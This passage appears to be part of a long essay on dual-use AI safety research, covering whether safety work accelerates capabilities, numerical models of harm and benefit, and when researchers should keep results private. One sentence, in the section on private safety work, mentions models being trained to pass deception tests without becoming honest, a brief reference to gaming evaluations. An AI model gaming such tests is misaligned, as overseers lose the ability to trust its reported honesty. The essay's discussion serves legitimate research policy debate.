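Calibration shows how a reasonable safety measure can end up measuring ability. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the actual outcome, where lower is better. Suppose one model is always 99% sure and is right 99% of the time, and another is always 60% sure and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but on yes-or-no questions the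 first has a Brier score of about 0.01 and the second 0.24. Across chat models, better Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with only 0.20 for a measure that leaves out this effect of accuracy.

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post that accompanied the paper, argues that safety researchers should work on properties that don't improve as models grow, because capabilities researchers will deliver the others anyway. Readers questioned the method. One pointed out that more capable models are often newer and may have had more safety training, which could produce a correlation by itself. A developer could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing which models to include. One of the paper's authors agreed that the correlations do not establish a cause and may not hold for later models, and thought that comparisons worked best among models trained in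 similar ways. The correlation for TruthfulQA had already changed, as it was weaker among weaker models. The authors thought the correlation for sycophancy might well change in the same way.

A bigger limitation is that the correlations only show that more capable models tend to score higher on some safety tests, whereas the dispute over dual-use research is about whether work that improves safety also improves capabilities. A technique might stop a model from repeating misconceptions without making it better at anything else, even though TruthfulQA scores usually rise with capability. And work on a property with a low correlation can still speed up AI development, for example if resistance to jailbreaks lets a company release a model it would otherwise have held back. Ren and colleagues also left out interpretability, one of the most disputed fields, because it had no well-established benchmarks.

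They did show that a company can raise many of its safety scores by training a larger model. They also found that warnings from a benchmark's creators do little to prevent this. Google DeepMind reported one part of BBQ, a test of social bias, as a safety result, even though that part is included only to check whether the model can answer ordinary questions. Scores on that part have a correlation of 0.77 with capabilities.

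### An estimate from three numbers

Paul Christiano offered a simple way to estimate the harm in 2023. He was replying to Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, in which the AI safety company argued that speeding up public progress towards AGI needs an overwhelming justification. Christiano also wanted to slow the development of unsafe AI, and agreed that researchers should prefer projects with fewer side effects if all else is equal. But he didn't think side effects were a major consideration in choosing safety projects, and he asked critics to put numbers on their claims. His own model has three:

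- **A** is the number of researchers working to prevent an existential catastrophe from AI, as a share of all AI researchers. He suggests 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly one defines the work.
- **B** is how much these researchers speed up capabilities when they ignore side effects, compared with how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly. He guesses 10%.
- **C** is the harm of speeding up capabilities by a month, divided by the good of speeding up safety research by a month. He guesses 10.

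Suppose all AI researchers working on capabilities would together produce one month of capabilities progress each month. In that time, safety researchers produce one month of safety progress and, as a side effect, add A × B months of capabilities progress. If each month of acceleration does C times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good, the harm is A × B × C times the benefit.

If A is 10%, a year of safety research brings capabilities forward by 1% of a year, or less than four days. With C at 10, that is as bad as losing about five weeks of safety progress, and the gain is a full year of it. Changing the guesses gives very different answers:

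| A | B | C | Harm as a share of the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 10 | 1% |
| 10% | 10% | 10 | 10% |
| 10% | 10% | 100 | 100% (break-even) |
| 10% | 100% | 10 | 100% (break-even) |
| 1% | 1,000% | 10 | 100% (break-even) |
| 10% | 1,000% | 10 | 1,000% |

Christiano's own figure is about 1%. He thinks research accounts for less than 30% of what shortens timelines, because better chips, experience with products and the training of new engineers matter too. He also expects that if safety researchers avoided 30% of possible topics, they would lose far more than 30% of their output, because they would crowd into the remaining topics.

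C would be 1 if a month's acceleration meant losing only a month of safety research. Christiano sets it higher because the world also loses a month of every other kind of preparation, and he expects it to rise as more people outside the field start preparing. Some people would put it much higher. One expert in *Anonymous advice*, a set of answers collected by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, imagines an alignment problem that takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one. If humanity can survive for only five years after inventing AGI, it can do half the work in that time but must do the other half beforehand, which takes ten years. Nothing can replace those ten years, so losing a month could be disastrous if there is barely enough time. Nate Soares has also argued that alignment work has to proceed in sequence, while capabilities work can be split among many people.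 Christiano disagrees and says Soares gave little evidence for this.

C could also be much lower if holding back progress now would only make it come later and more abruptly, as Christiano argued about RLHF. He finds it plausible that a year's advance now shortens overall timelines by only half a year, because progress also depends on things that take time, such as building chips and raising money. The world would then lose a year now and get half a year back near the end of the timeline. If time near the end is twice as valuable, the two cancel out and C is roughly zero. In 2023, Christiano guessed that faster progress had been good on balance until around the time of GPT-3 and had since become harmful, though less harmful than it looks.

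Christiano considers B the most interesting disagreement. He thinks many people in the safety community would put it near 100%, and closer to 1,000% for good alignment work, because they believe people who take AGI seriously have unusually good ideas about how to build it. Their main example is RLHF. Christiano replies that clever ideas have mattered less to progress than the willingness to spend money on bigger models. He thinks safety-minded people did speed up AI, but almost entirely on purpose, especially when OpenAI trained GPT-3. If he is right, B can be low for safety research even though the safety community as a whole has had a large effect on timelines.

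The formula describes an average safety researcher, but people choose between particular projects. If a project has the usual side effects but only a tenth of the usual safety benefit, the harm rises from 10% of the benefit to 100%. Christiano suspects that people who call a project harmful usually just doubt that it helps with safety. If they are right, the project would be a waste of time even with no side effects, and arguing about B doesn't address their doubt.

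Conjecture also feared small side effects because progress compounds, so a small gain today grows into a large one later. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in the comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* that compounding does not make dangerous capabilities arrive any sooner than the original gain did. Suppose capabilities double every year and a discovery raises them by 10%. The field would have made that gain in about seven weeks anyway, so every later milestone arrives about seven weeks early, even though the gap in capabilities keeps growing.

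Shah is right if growth is steadily exponential. But if the growth rate rises, as it might when AI does more of the research, a 10% gain saves more time early than late, because the field would have taken longer to make it. Nobody in the exchange had a well-supported model of AI progress, and Conjecture said its curve was only an illustration.

### How many people is a researcher competing with?

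Another approach is to count the people doing similar work, since one more among thousands can hardly matter. An expert in the 80,000 Hours collection applied this to the roughly 6,000 authors who attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021. One extra person adds 1/6,000, which the expert thought was small compared with the good a safety-minded person could do in the field. The expert excluded large companies and funders from the argument, and believed that shortening timelines did not reduce safety much at that point.

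In *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, Charlie Steiner estimates that the relevant field is far smaller. He starts with perhaps 300,000 people working on AI and 300 on alignment. But ICML, another large conference, had only about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning in 2022, so one good paper adds about 2% to that subject for the year. Most of those papers dealt with present-day products. Someone who studies robustness because of AGI will look for a kind that would matter in a superintelligent system, which is also the kind that helps people build one. Steiner guesses that effectively about ten people are working on that kind.

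The two figures are closer than they look, because the first is a share of all machine learning and the second is a share of one narrow topic. If that topic accounts for 1/600 of progress towards AGI, a tenth of it is 1/6,000 of that progress, and both estimates are right. Choosing between them would require knowing how much the topic matters to AGI, which neither author estimates.

Averages based on head counts can also mislead if a few people matter much more than the rest. Another of the 80,000 Hours experts says that top researchers are individually responsible for large amounts of progress, and one more considers the case of someone whose single insight would bring AGI six months closer.

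### Can anyone separate alignment from capabilities research?

All these estimates assume that people can tell safety research from capabilities research. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the distinction works for describing AI systems but not for classifying research, because the effects of research are so unpredictable. Physicists who studied the motions of the planets found laws that also apply on Earth, and Ngo expects big discoveries about neural networks to be just as widely useful. For instance, techniques for catching a model's mistakes may also become important for producing its training data. Safety researchers also disagree about which effects are good, since that depends on how hard they think alignment is.

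Ngo also objects that most machine learning research improves performance on some narrow task and has little to do with AGI. He calls this applications research and says it makes popular counts of alignment and capabilities researchers very misleading. If he is right, the figure of 6,000 is too high, and Christiano's A should be higher because safety researchers make up a bigger share of the people whose work is relevant to AGI.

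Ngo would rather classify research by its approach. He values looking for a model's worst behaviour over improving its average behaviour, and explaining a model's thinking over just getting results. His scheme runs from making models larger at one extreme to agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to pursue goals, at the other. The scheme may be a good guide to what is worth studying, but it doesn't measure how much a project advances capabilities. Ngo himself mentions that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute kept its work on agent foundations secret, partly because it thought the results might advance capabilities.

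The distinction between alignment and capabilities may still be good enough for many cases. A contributor to the forum discussion *Alignment and capabilities* accepts that alignment is part of capabilities if "capabilities" means anything that makes AI more useful, but says it is a very small part. Faster chips, better programming tools and the transformer all made AI more capable without helping to align it. People can recognise clear cases like these even if they disagree about how to classify RLHF.

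### Should researchers weigh the harm at all?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and had the idea for the study by Ren and colleagues, agrees that the aim is to improve the balance between safety and capabilities, but he thinks researchers shouldn't choose projects by weighing harm against benefit. Researchers are uncertain, compete with one another, and have strong incentives to make models more powerful, so they will tend to talk themselves into projects that advance capabilities. Hendrycks therefore wants them to aim for minimal effects on general capabilities, and to measure those effects. He thinks a clear rule matters even more if many more researchers are to join the field. He concedes that people won't always meet this standard and that he may be unusually averse to risk.

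Christiano objected that the rule excludes too much useful work. In his view, a project that yields ten units of safety and one of capabilities is better than one that yields one unit of safety and none of capabilities, if both take the same effort. He would multiply the acceleration by some exchange rate, subtract the result from the safety benefit, and choose the project with the highest net benefit. He compared the rule to moral rules that forbid an act whatever its consequences, and said the usual arguments for such rules mostly don't apply here.

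They also disagreed about what to count. Christiano pointed out that research which makes AI more reliable or truthful also makes it more valuable. Hendrycks counted only general abilities, such as prediction, reasoning and planning. He accepted that safer products may sell better, but considered this effect very small compared with working on capabilities directly. He also warned that objecting to every indirect effect would rule out too much, since even talking about the dangers of AI draws attention to it.

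The case for Hendrycks's rule depends on how biased researchers are. Suppose A is 10% and C is 10, and a researcher guesses that B is 10% when it is 100%. The researcher will think the harm is a tenth of the benefit when the two are equal. Errors of that size are easy to make, because nobody has measured B. But it isn't obvious which way researchers err. Conjecture argued that money and prestige favour capabilities, so people will too easily find arguments for advancing them. Shah replied that alignment researchers often feel pressure in the other direction, from friends who disapprove of capabilities work and from their own discomfort at possibly contributing to a catastrophe.

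A strict rule is most useful when a researcher has several good projects and some of them have few side effects, but it is hard to defend when the only promising approach to an important problem would also make models more useful. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 post from the technology company AE Studio, treats this overlap as an advantage, because even companies that care little about safety will adopt techniques that keep them competitive. *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI*, published by AE Studio in 2025, repeats the argument. But a technique can be widely adopted and still be inadequate for more powerful systems, and the 2024 post says that RLHF probably won't scale.

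### What safety researchers say

Two surveys give some idea of how common these views are. 80,000 Hours asked the 22 people it considered best informed whether someone who wants to reduce the risk from AI should take a role that also advances capabilities. It chose people it knew disagreed. Eleven replied anonymously, in their own words.

The experts 80,000 Hours asked gave widely different answers. One thinks the harm of speeding up capabilities completely outweighs benefits such as influence over other researchers, but makes an exception for some work done in private. Another says the community worries too much, because one engineer usually makes little difference. A third thinks the considerations on each side are of similar size and advises against being confident in any answer. Perhaps the most useful reply separates work on the real bottlenecks to AGI, such as making large models cheaper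 to train, from everything else that people call capabilities research. This expert thinks publishing bottleneck work probably does net harm, but expects most alignment projects that have some effect on bottlenecks to be worth doing. Because 80,000 Hours picked people for their range of views and half of them didn't answer, the replies don't show how common each view is among researchers.

AE Studio's survey was larger. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports the answers of about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through posts on the forum LessWrong. The company offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", then predicted how the community as a whole would respond.

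About 70% of survey respondents disagreed somewhat or strongly with the statement "Alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done." About 65% disagreed that "Advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals." Respondents had expected the community to be much more hostile to capabilities than it was.

A commenter on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a longer version of the report, had quit the questionnaire partway through and suspected that most people who finished it were junior. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. The respondents included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. This reasonably addresses the concern about experience, but people who read LessWrong and volunteer for a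 survey may still differ from the rest of the field.

The wording is a more serious problem, and two respondents complained that it was unclear. Almost any research has "some probability" of advancing capabilities, so someone could reject the first statement and still think side effects should rule out many projects. Berg and colleagues suggest that respondents think capabilities are advancing too fast for alignment research to make much difference, but they did not ask about the size of the effect. The survey does show that few alignment researchers want a complete ban on dual-use work, and that this isn't because they are content with the pace of AI. More than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing its development, so at least roughly three in ten must both want AI to slow down and reject such a ban.

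## Should capabilities-adjacent work be done only where results stay private?

Some researchers who expect a catastrophe from AGI advise colleagues to do capabilities-adjacent work only in private, if they do it at all. The advice makes most sense for a rare insight into how to build AGI, held by a team that would not use it to build an unsafe system. It is much weaker for ordinary safety research, which few capabilities researchers read and which other developers may need. It also does little to justify secrecy at a frontier company, because the company can still use whatever it keeps private.

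### The advice and its conditions

Expert 3 in the anonymous 80,000 Hours collection gives the fullest version of the view that capabilities-adjacent work should stay private. This expert thinks capabilities are running ahead of alignment, so capabilities work mainly brings disaster closer. But alignment research sometimes advances capabilities too, and some people will do capabilities research whatever anyone tells them. Expert 3 therefore accepts such work, but only if the team keeps it strictly private, understands the danger, and is well able to refrain from deploying an unsafe system.

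The condition about deployment is harder to meet than it sounds. A team that intends to hold back must also notice when its system is unsafe, which Expert 3 considers much more difficult than trying to make it safe. If several teams believe they meet the conditions, the most overoptimistic one determines the outcome for everyone, so the advice gives less protection as more teams follow it. For example, if each of five teams has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one team makes this mistake is 41%.

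Expert 5 in the same collection believes that nobody has a plan for stopping AGI from destroying the world, and objects to anything that helps or encourages other developers. "Closed is cooperating. Open is defecting," Expert 5 writes. The objection covers publishing advances, releasing models or code, pointing out which techniques lay behind a secret advance, showing off exciting abilities, and making AI companies look profitable. Expert 5 advises anyone who wants a job in AI to pick a company that doesn't push the frontier, get a clear statement that its research will always be closed, and avoid colleagues who will be sad to miss out on the prestige of publishing.

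Rob Bensinger, in *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work* (2022), paraphrased the similar views of a colleague, Nate Soares. Soares would like the whole field to pause capabilities work until people understand alignment better. He thinks researchers who won't pause should at least stop publishing their capabilities work, and should not even announce that something can be done while keeping the method secret.

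The argument for keeping results private is that some of what alignment researchers learn would help anyone build AGI. Far more people are trying to build it than to align it, and the least careful of them may do the most damage. A researcher who publishes an insight gives it to all of them and can't take it back. A private group can still use the insight for alignment, which may be valuable. One of Bensinger's readers argued that someone who doesn't understand how models learn will be worse at alignment, and that lacking insights nobody has discovered yet probably hurts alignment work in the same way.

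Announcing that an idea works, even without saying how, can do harm because the method is often not the main obstacle. Suppose a company thinks an idea has a 10% chance of working, would cost $100 million to test, and would be worth $500 million if it worked. The expected return is $50 million, less than the cost of the test, so the company doesn't run it. If a rival then announces that the idea works, the expected return rises to nearly $500 million and the test is clearly worth running. Another reader of Bensinger's post pointed out that outsiders often know roughly where a group has been looking, which narrows the search further. Bensinger agreed that such announcements can speed others up a lot.

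Researchers who stop publishing on a subject can reveal that it has become important. After American and British physicists stopped publishing on fission in 1940, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that this very active subject had disappeared from the journals. He cited this in a letter urging Stalin to start a bomb project, though it isn't clear that Stalin read it. A group avoids this problem if it has always kept its work private, rather than suddenly going quiet after a breakthrough.

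### Work that takes years however many people do it

Expert 3's strongest argument concerns time. In the example already described, of a 20-year problem that takes only 10 years with an AGI to study, each year of work before AGI solves a twentieth of the problem and each year afterwards solves a tenth. If researchers work for x years before AGI and y years after it, they finish in time only if

x/20 + y/10 ≥ 1.

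The example allows five years between AGI and disaster, so x must be at least 10. That figure depends heavily on how long people survive after AGI:

| Years between AGI and disaster | Years of work needed before AGI |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 10 |
| 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 |

Expert 3 uses the example to argue against people who say real alignment work must wait for more capable systems. The expert thinks they are partly right, since some work will become much easier, but that waiting uses up irreplaceable time.

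Privacy matters here because the five years end when somebody careless builds and releases an AGI. Suppose a private team gets its own AGI a year sooner and nobody else speeds up. The team trades a year of slow work for a year of fast work, so it solves a twentieth more of the problem than it otherwise would have. If everybody else also speeds up by a year, the team loses the year of slow work but still has only five years with its AGI, so it solves a twentieth less. The gain and loss cancel out if everybody else speeds up by six months. By these numbers, private capabilities work helps if less than half of the acceleration reaches other developers, and does harm if more than half does.

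Expert 3 does not draw that conclusion, and guesses that even very private capabilities work uses up time the world needs. The calculation also assumes that a team can study an AGI safely for years, which is much of what is in doubt. The expert makes a clear exception only for private advances that follow necessarily from the alignment work that most needs time, and thinks few people can identify that work.

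*A note about differential technological development* (Soares, 2022) makes a similar argument. Suppose that aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Many people can share 900 of them, in pieces that take five years each. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help. If AGI is 26 years away, work that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it also completes all 900 shareable person-years, because the 25-year pieces won't be finished in time. Soares thinks that observing how models behave is mostly shareable, while finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is not. In mathematics and physics, a new generation has often had to grow up with a flawed theory before anyone could replace it.

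The figures are only illustrations, and readers of the note questioned the division behind them. One asked whether building AGI also has a slow part. If it does, researchers who advance only the shareable part may not bring AGI any closer. Another noted that the examples all came from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering often goes faster with more people, as in wartime. The answer was that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows even in principle what solving it would involve.

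AI may also change how much of the work can be done in parallel. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) proposes that the speed of research is limited by either raw resources or the means of dividing up the work and combining the results, whichever is scarcer. Teams of AI agents, such as those Anthropic has developed, improve the means of dividing work and let one project use more computing power at once. Better teams might shorten some of Soares's 25-year pieces. They would also speed up capabilities research, perhaps by more, since Carlsmith expects conceptual alignment work to be among the hardest to automate. So 20 years may be much too long for a problem of this kind, but that doesn't mean there is time to spare.

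### How long does a secret last?

Soares accepts that information leaks and that private capabilities research still brings AGI closer, though perhaps by much less than published research. There is little evidence about how fast information leaks. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum post, reports a former OpenAI employee's view that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". The post presents this as a way for neighbouring companies to share safety work without official permission, but capabilities insights can spread the same way. This is one person's impression, and it doesn't indicate whether a typical secret lasts two months or two years.

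Groups also give their secrets away in pieces. Expert 3 expects that most teams that promise to be private when it matters will publish a "trail of breadcrumbs" leading to their insights. Expert 3 also expects them to say they have to publish to hire the best people, and to become private only when it is too late. A careful researcher acting in good faith can make the same mistake by publishing nearly all of a series of small results because each looks harmless, then finding that they combine into something dangerous. Keeping the last result secret achieves little if readers can work it out from the earlier ones.

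Keeping a result secret, even if it never leaks, slows rivals only until they discover it themselves. If they would take 18 months to find it, publishing today speeds them up by 18 months and a leak after six months speeds them up by 12, so the six months of secrecy prevent a third of the acceleration. If they would find it in four months, publishing speeds them up by four months at most, and a leak after six months has no effect.

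Secrecy is most useful for results that nobody else is close to finding, but people are bad at judging how original their ideas are. When many people have the same idea, secrecy is hard to maintain because the person who thinks the idea is least risky is likely to publish first, a problem researchers call the unilateralist's curse.

### Private teams and private companies

A team can meet Expert 3's conditions if it keeps its results from everyone and doesn't build dangerous systems with them. A frontier company usually cannot, even if it keeps its results from competitors, because it plans to use those results in its next model.

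Suppose the leading company will build AGI in 60 months and its nearest rival in 66. A researcher at the leading company then makes a discovery that saves three months. The first AGI arrives after 57 months, whether or not the company publishes. If it publishes, the rival also saves three months and arrives after 63 months instead of 66. Keeping the discovery private therefore lengthens the company's lead from six months to nine without delaying the first AGI.

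A longer lead is useful if the company uses it to work on safety. It could study its system for nine months before the rival catches up, and wait to release it until it knows the system is safe. But if it releases the system immediately, the world loses three months and gains nothing. The discovery's effect therefore depends much more on what the company does with its lead than on whether it publishes. If the company is far behind, however, a private discovery may not affect the date of the first AGI.

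Companies also have selfish reasons to be secretive. *On closed-door AI safety research* accepts that a company may be right to withhold safety research that would help competitors build more capable models, but points out that the company may want that benefit for itself. Even if a company keeps its methods secret, its products can attract money and competitors to the field. By Expert 5's standard, a company that sells a popular chatbot isn't closed, however little it publishes.

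In the comments on his note, Soares said that an employer's commitment not to advance the public frontier reduces the damage its researchers do, and that Anthropic seemed to be doing best in this respect. He wrote this in 2022, before Anthropic had released a chatbot.

The researcher Stephen Casper suggested instead that people who take on risky projects should have no stake in any resulting windfall, which rules out most employees of frontier companies because they own shares in them. He was contributing to *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), a discussion organised by Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan. (Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the steps by which a network produces its answers.) Casper also thinks that researchers should often avoid work that is too dangerous to publish. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, similarly said that if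 publishing a project would do harm, the researcher could probably have chosen a better one.

Doing capabilities-adjacent work only where results stay private requires researchers to decide where to work at the start of a project, before there is anything to leak. This works only if they can predict what they will find. Safety projects sometimes produce unexpected capabilities insights, which is a good objection to treating privacy as a general solution.

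### Should alignment researchers stop publishing?

Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, goes much further than Soares and has asked people to stop publishing ideas and research about AI altogether, including work on interpretability, and to share it only with alignment researchers they trust. People have to solve alignment before anyone builds a superintelligence, so Leake judges a publication by whether it helps alignment more than capabilities. Leake thinks it almost never does, because the people trying to build any superintelligence at all are far more numerous and have far more resources, and because an aligned design is only a few changes away from an unaligned one. Leake also suspects that people who worry about alignment reason better on average, so they would be more likely to have the useful ideas already and would gain less from reading about them.

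Leake also rejects some common excuses for publishing, arguing that mentioning an already public idea still draws attention to it and that the tiny effects of individual papers add up. Leake admits that there is no good system for sharing research privately and that alignment would be harder to solve without publication, but thinks withholding research would still be better than the present situation.

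An OpenAI researcher replied that it is very hard to come up with ideas that help capabilities much, and even harder to get anyone to listen. Machine learning produces far more plausible ideas than anyone can test, and most of them fail, so the valuable knowledge is which ones work. Researchers learn to ignore new ideas until they see strong experimental results or a respected colleague vouches for them. Another respondent added that people outside the leading companies tend to overestimate how new their ideas are, and never find this out if they are too afraid to test them. Someone else argued that people can't do their best thinking in extreme secrecy, and asked where the ban would end, since Alan Turing's work also contributed to AI.

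These are good arguments against a ban on discussing ideas, but they also support Soares's narrower rule. If the valuable knowledge is which ideas work, a cautious researcher should hesitate to announce a successful experiment.

John Wentworth, an alignment theorist, takes a more relaxed approach he calls the "Nobody Cares" model. Most papers have almost no readers. People who build AI systems know that few theoretical ideas work in practice and that even the good ones take months to apply, so they wait for an impressive demonstration or a famous author. Theorists can therefore safely publish most of their work if they are little known outside alignment, produce no striking demonstrations, and don't advance capabilities directly. They also have to stay obscure, because if they became famous, people would go back and read their old papers.

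If a result is directly useful, however, Wentworth thinks the researcher should not publish it and perhaps should tell nobody, because even a few readers might turn it into a demonstration that everyone notices. He would reserve precautions against spies for the rare result that could produce a very large gain immediately.

Another researcher, Steven Byrnes, objected that the readers to worry about are not typical. If trains were the fastest vehicles, someone who needed better heat-resistant tiles to build the first rocket would ignore the news about trains and search the obscure literature on tiles. Similarly, a pioneer with a new approach to AGI may look for exactly the theory that most people ignore. Wentworth found this largely convincing and said he would have to rethink his position.

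A few capabilities researchers read safety work closely, as the Stanford group did with the discovery of induction heads. Hobbhahn and Chan report that two capabilities papers cited this discovery as a core motivation, but they think such interpretability work has otherwise contributed very little to capabilities.

Relying on obscurity also makes alignment research less likely to influence whoever builds AGI, since they may never read it. One theorist argued that alignment needs to attract money and talented people, many of whom want recognition, and that it can't do this while staying obscure. The theorist accepts the risk of helping capabilities in exchange for a better chance that AGI's builders will use theory and not just trial and error.

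### What secrecy costs safety

Secrecy can slow alignment as well as capabilities. Suppose working in isolation makes everything in Expert 3's example take 10% longer, so the problem takes 22 years without an AGI and 11 years with one. In the five years after AGI, researchers now solve 5/11 of the problem, and they need 12 years beforehand to solve the rest, instead of 10. Secrecy therefore has to delay AGI by two years just to make up for the lost efficiency. A small group that already talks freely may lose very little, but a researcher who follows Leake's advice and tells nobody could lose much more than 10%.

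The most obvious loss from keeping results private is outside checking. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that safety claims need especially strong evidence. Ordinary AI research shows what a system can do, but alignment research has to show that a system won't do something terrible, even rarely and even if it is trying to hide its faults. None of the ten alignment papers Navaie examined cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result.

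Only one person judged the papers in this pilot study. With no cases in ten, the true rate could still be about 28%. The method would also miss any replication that came out after the paper. Still, if outside checks are this rare even for published research, a private group may give up less checking than its critics suppose. It does give up the chance that an unknown reader will notice a mistake. That may matter most for the deployment decision in Expert 3's conditions, since a team that is wrongly confident in its system has nobody outside to correct it.

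Secrecy also wastes effort. *On closed-door AI safety research* points out that each company needs its own team for every problem if none of them share their work. Outside researchers have to guess what the companies are doing, so they sometimes repeat it and sometimes skip an obvious problem because they wrongly assume a company is working on it. The post suggests that companies that build their own safety teams may understand the methods better than companies that copy them, but that seems a small benefit compared with the effort of doing the same research several times.

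The most serious drawback of keeping results private is that a developer may release a dangerous model that a competitor already knew how to make safer. Companies can gain from letting this happen, because a reputation as the only safe developer attracts business customers, and unpublished safety methods will put a company ahead if governments tighten the rules. A company may also hide a method that works but costs too much, because publishing it would lead people to ask why the company doesn't use it.

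In a 2025 interview study that the post describes, Sandhaus and colleagues found that self-driving car companies were reluctant to share crash data, partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. The evidence about AI companies is less clear. One former OpenAI employee wrote that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. A current researcher there said the company publishes most of its research on existential risk, while another former employee described resistance to publications that drew attention to such risks. The post's author thinks ordinary reasons, such as lack of time to write papers, may explain most of what stays unpublished.

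Some safety work should stay private for reasons other than the risk of speeding up AI. Hobbhahn and Chan recommend holding some tests for deception in reserve, because developers might otherwise train models to pass those tests without becoming honest. Instructions for bypassing the safeguards of a publicly available model could help criminals immediately. Researchers can withhold these particular tests and instructions and still publish the rest of their work.

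### When does publication help defenders more?

The argument for openness is well developed in computer security. Researchers who find a flaw in software usually tell the maker, allow time for a repair, and then publish. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether the same reasoning works for AI, comparing how much a publication helps people who want to misuse a technology with how much it helps those who want to prevent misuse.

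How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing it from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe call this "counterfactual possession". It also depends on whether attackers can understand the research and have the resources to use it. Publication therefore makes the biggest difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it.

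Different kinds of release help different people. A deep scientific insight helps strong research groups that had narrowly missed it. Code helps less skilled groups, since strong groups could write their own from the paper. A finished model helps people who can't afford to train one.

The same considerations apply to defenders, along with some others. A publication helps them more if it gets additional people to work on a defence, if a good defence is possible, and if that defence is easy to distribute. Software meets all three conditions well, because a repair often takes only weeks and can reach millions of computers automatically. Physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant replacing locks by hand. Publishing designs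 for enriching uranium is worse still, because designs that help someone make a bomb don't help anyone build a shelter.

Shevlane and Dafoe think much AI research is more like locks than software, because the weaknesses it helps people exploit are hard to patch. For example, criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. This worked because people recognise one another by voice, which no update can fix. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, but they set aside its other benefits, such as scientific progress.

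Shevlane and Dafoe's framework explains why warnings about a danger don't always help, but it doesn't fit dual-use safety research very well because they designed it for deliberate misuse. In an appendix, they suggest extending it to careless users, and note that the main remedy is then to fix the technology itself. Unlike an attacker, an AI company that reads about a better alignment method can use it to make its own dangerous model safer. The case for publishing such a method is therefore considerably stronger than it would be if the readers were attackers, provided the company wants to use the method and it really works.

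The framework also doesn't account for research that shortens the time until AGI. A paper on training efficiency can do this without being misused, and readers have no obvious defence to develop. Frontier companies also have enough skill and money to apply almost any result, so for them the main question is whether they would have found it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe would disregard the related excuse that another researcher will soon publish the same thing, and would instead ask what the whole field should decide.

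### Sharing a result with some people

Researchers can also share results with a limited audience. Hobbhahn and Chan suggest showing a risky result to a few trusted people first and publishing low-risk work widely. A private document reaches the fewest readers. A post on an alignment forum reaches more people, many of whom care about safety, while a public preprint or conference paper reaches a large audience that mostly doesn't. Hobbhahn and Chan note that most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a fairly small group working on similar problems, so a narrow audience can be enough. A wider audience mainly helps the author's career and the growth of the field.

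They consider a new explanation of how networks work riskier than a method for detecting what information a network contains, and they see very little risk in another example of a known finding. They also warn against learning too much from experience, because a few results account for most of the good and harm that research does. Someone who has safely published five minor papers therefore has little evidence that a major one will be safe.

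Trusted sharing needs some preparation. Lucius, a contributor to their discussion, thinks people may need to understand a language model well enough to write one by hand before they can reliably detect deception, and that this understanding would probably also lead to much more capable models. He recommended that organisations set up confidentiality agreements with each other early, even if the agreements relied only on honour, because working them out later would use up time when it was most valuable. Soares has said he would welcome a network of this kind, in which interpretability researchers at different organisations share freely and promise not to use what they learn to advance capabilities.

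Navaie proposes a more formal system with four levels: full publication, publication with sensitive parts removed, access for approved outsiders, and delayed release. The system is based on the practice of drug companies, which keep their manufacturing methods secret but publish their trial plans and the harmful effects they find. An AI developer could likewise reveal how it tested a model without revealing how it built it. That would preserve much of the outside checking that secrecy removes, and it suits safety claims about finished models well.

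Navaie's rules suit a secret capabilities insight less well. They require a committee that includes outsiders to approve each restriction. Its members must write down who could misuse the material, how much harm they could do, whether removing some details would be enough, and when to review the decision. They then sign a public record of what kind of material they have withheld, and anyone may challenge it. Navaie argues that this record makes the decision accountable without revealing the secret. But competitors who see a record that a well-known group has withheld a training method learn that there is something worth looking for. Soares wants researchers to avoid this kind of announcement.

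## What rules on publishing have research groups adopted?

Two safety groups, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Conjecture, made secrecy the default for work that might advance capabilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish less than they once did about how they build models, and Anthropic has never published much about this. These companies usually have both safety and commercial reasons to withhold such details, so their motives are hard to tell apart. There is very little evidence that any of these policies slowed progress towards AGI. The newest rules apply to outside evaluators, who agreed in October and November 2026 to work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. These evaluators can publish their conclusions, but not always the evidence.

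### Secrecy as the default

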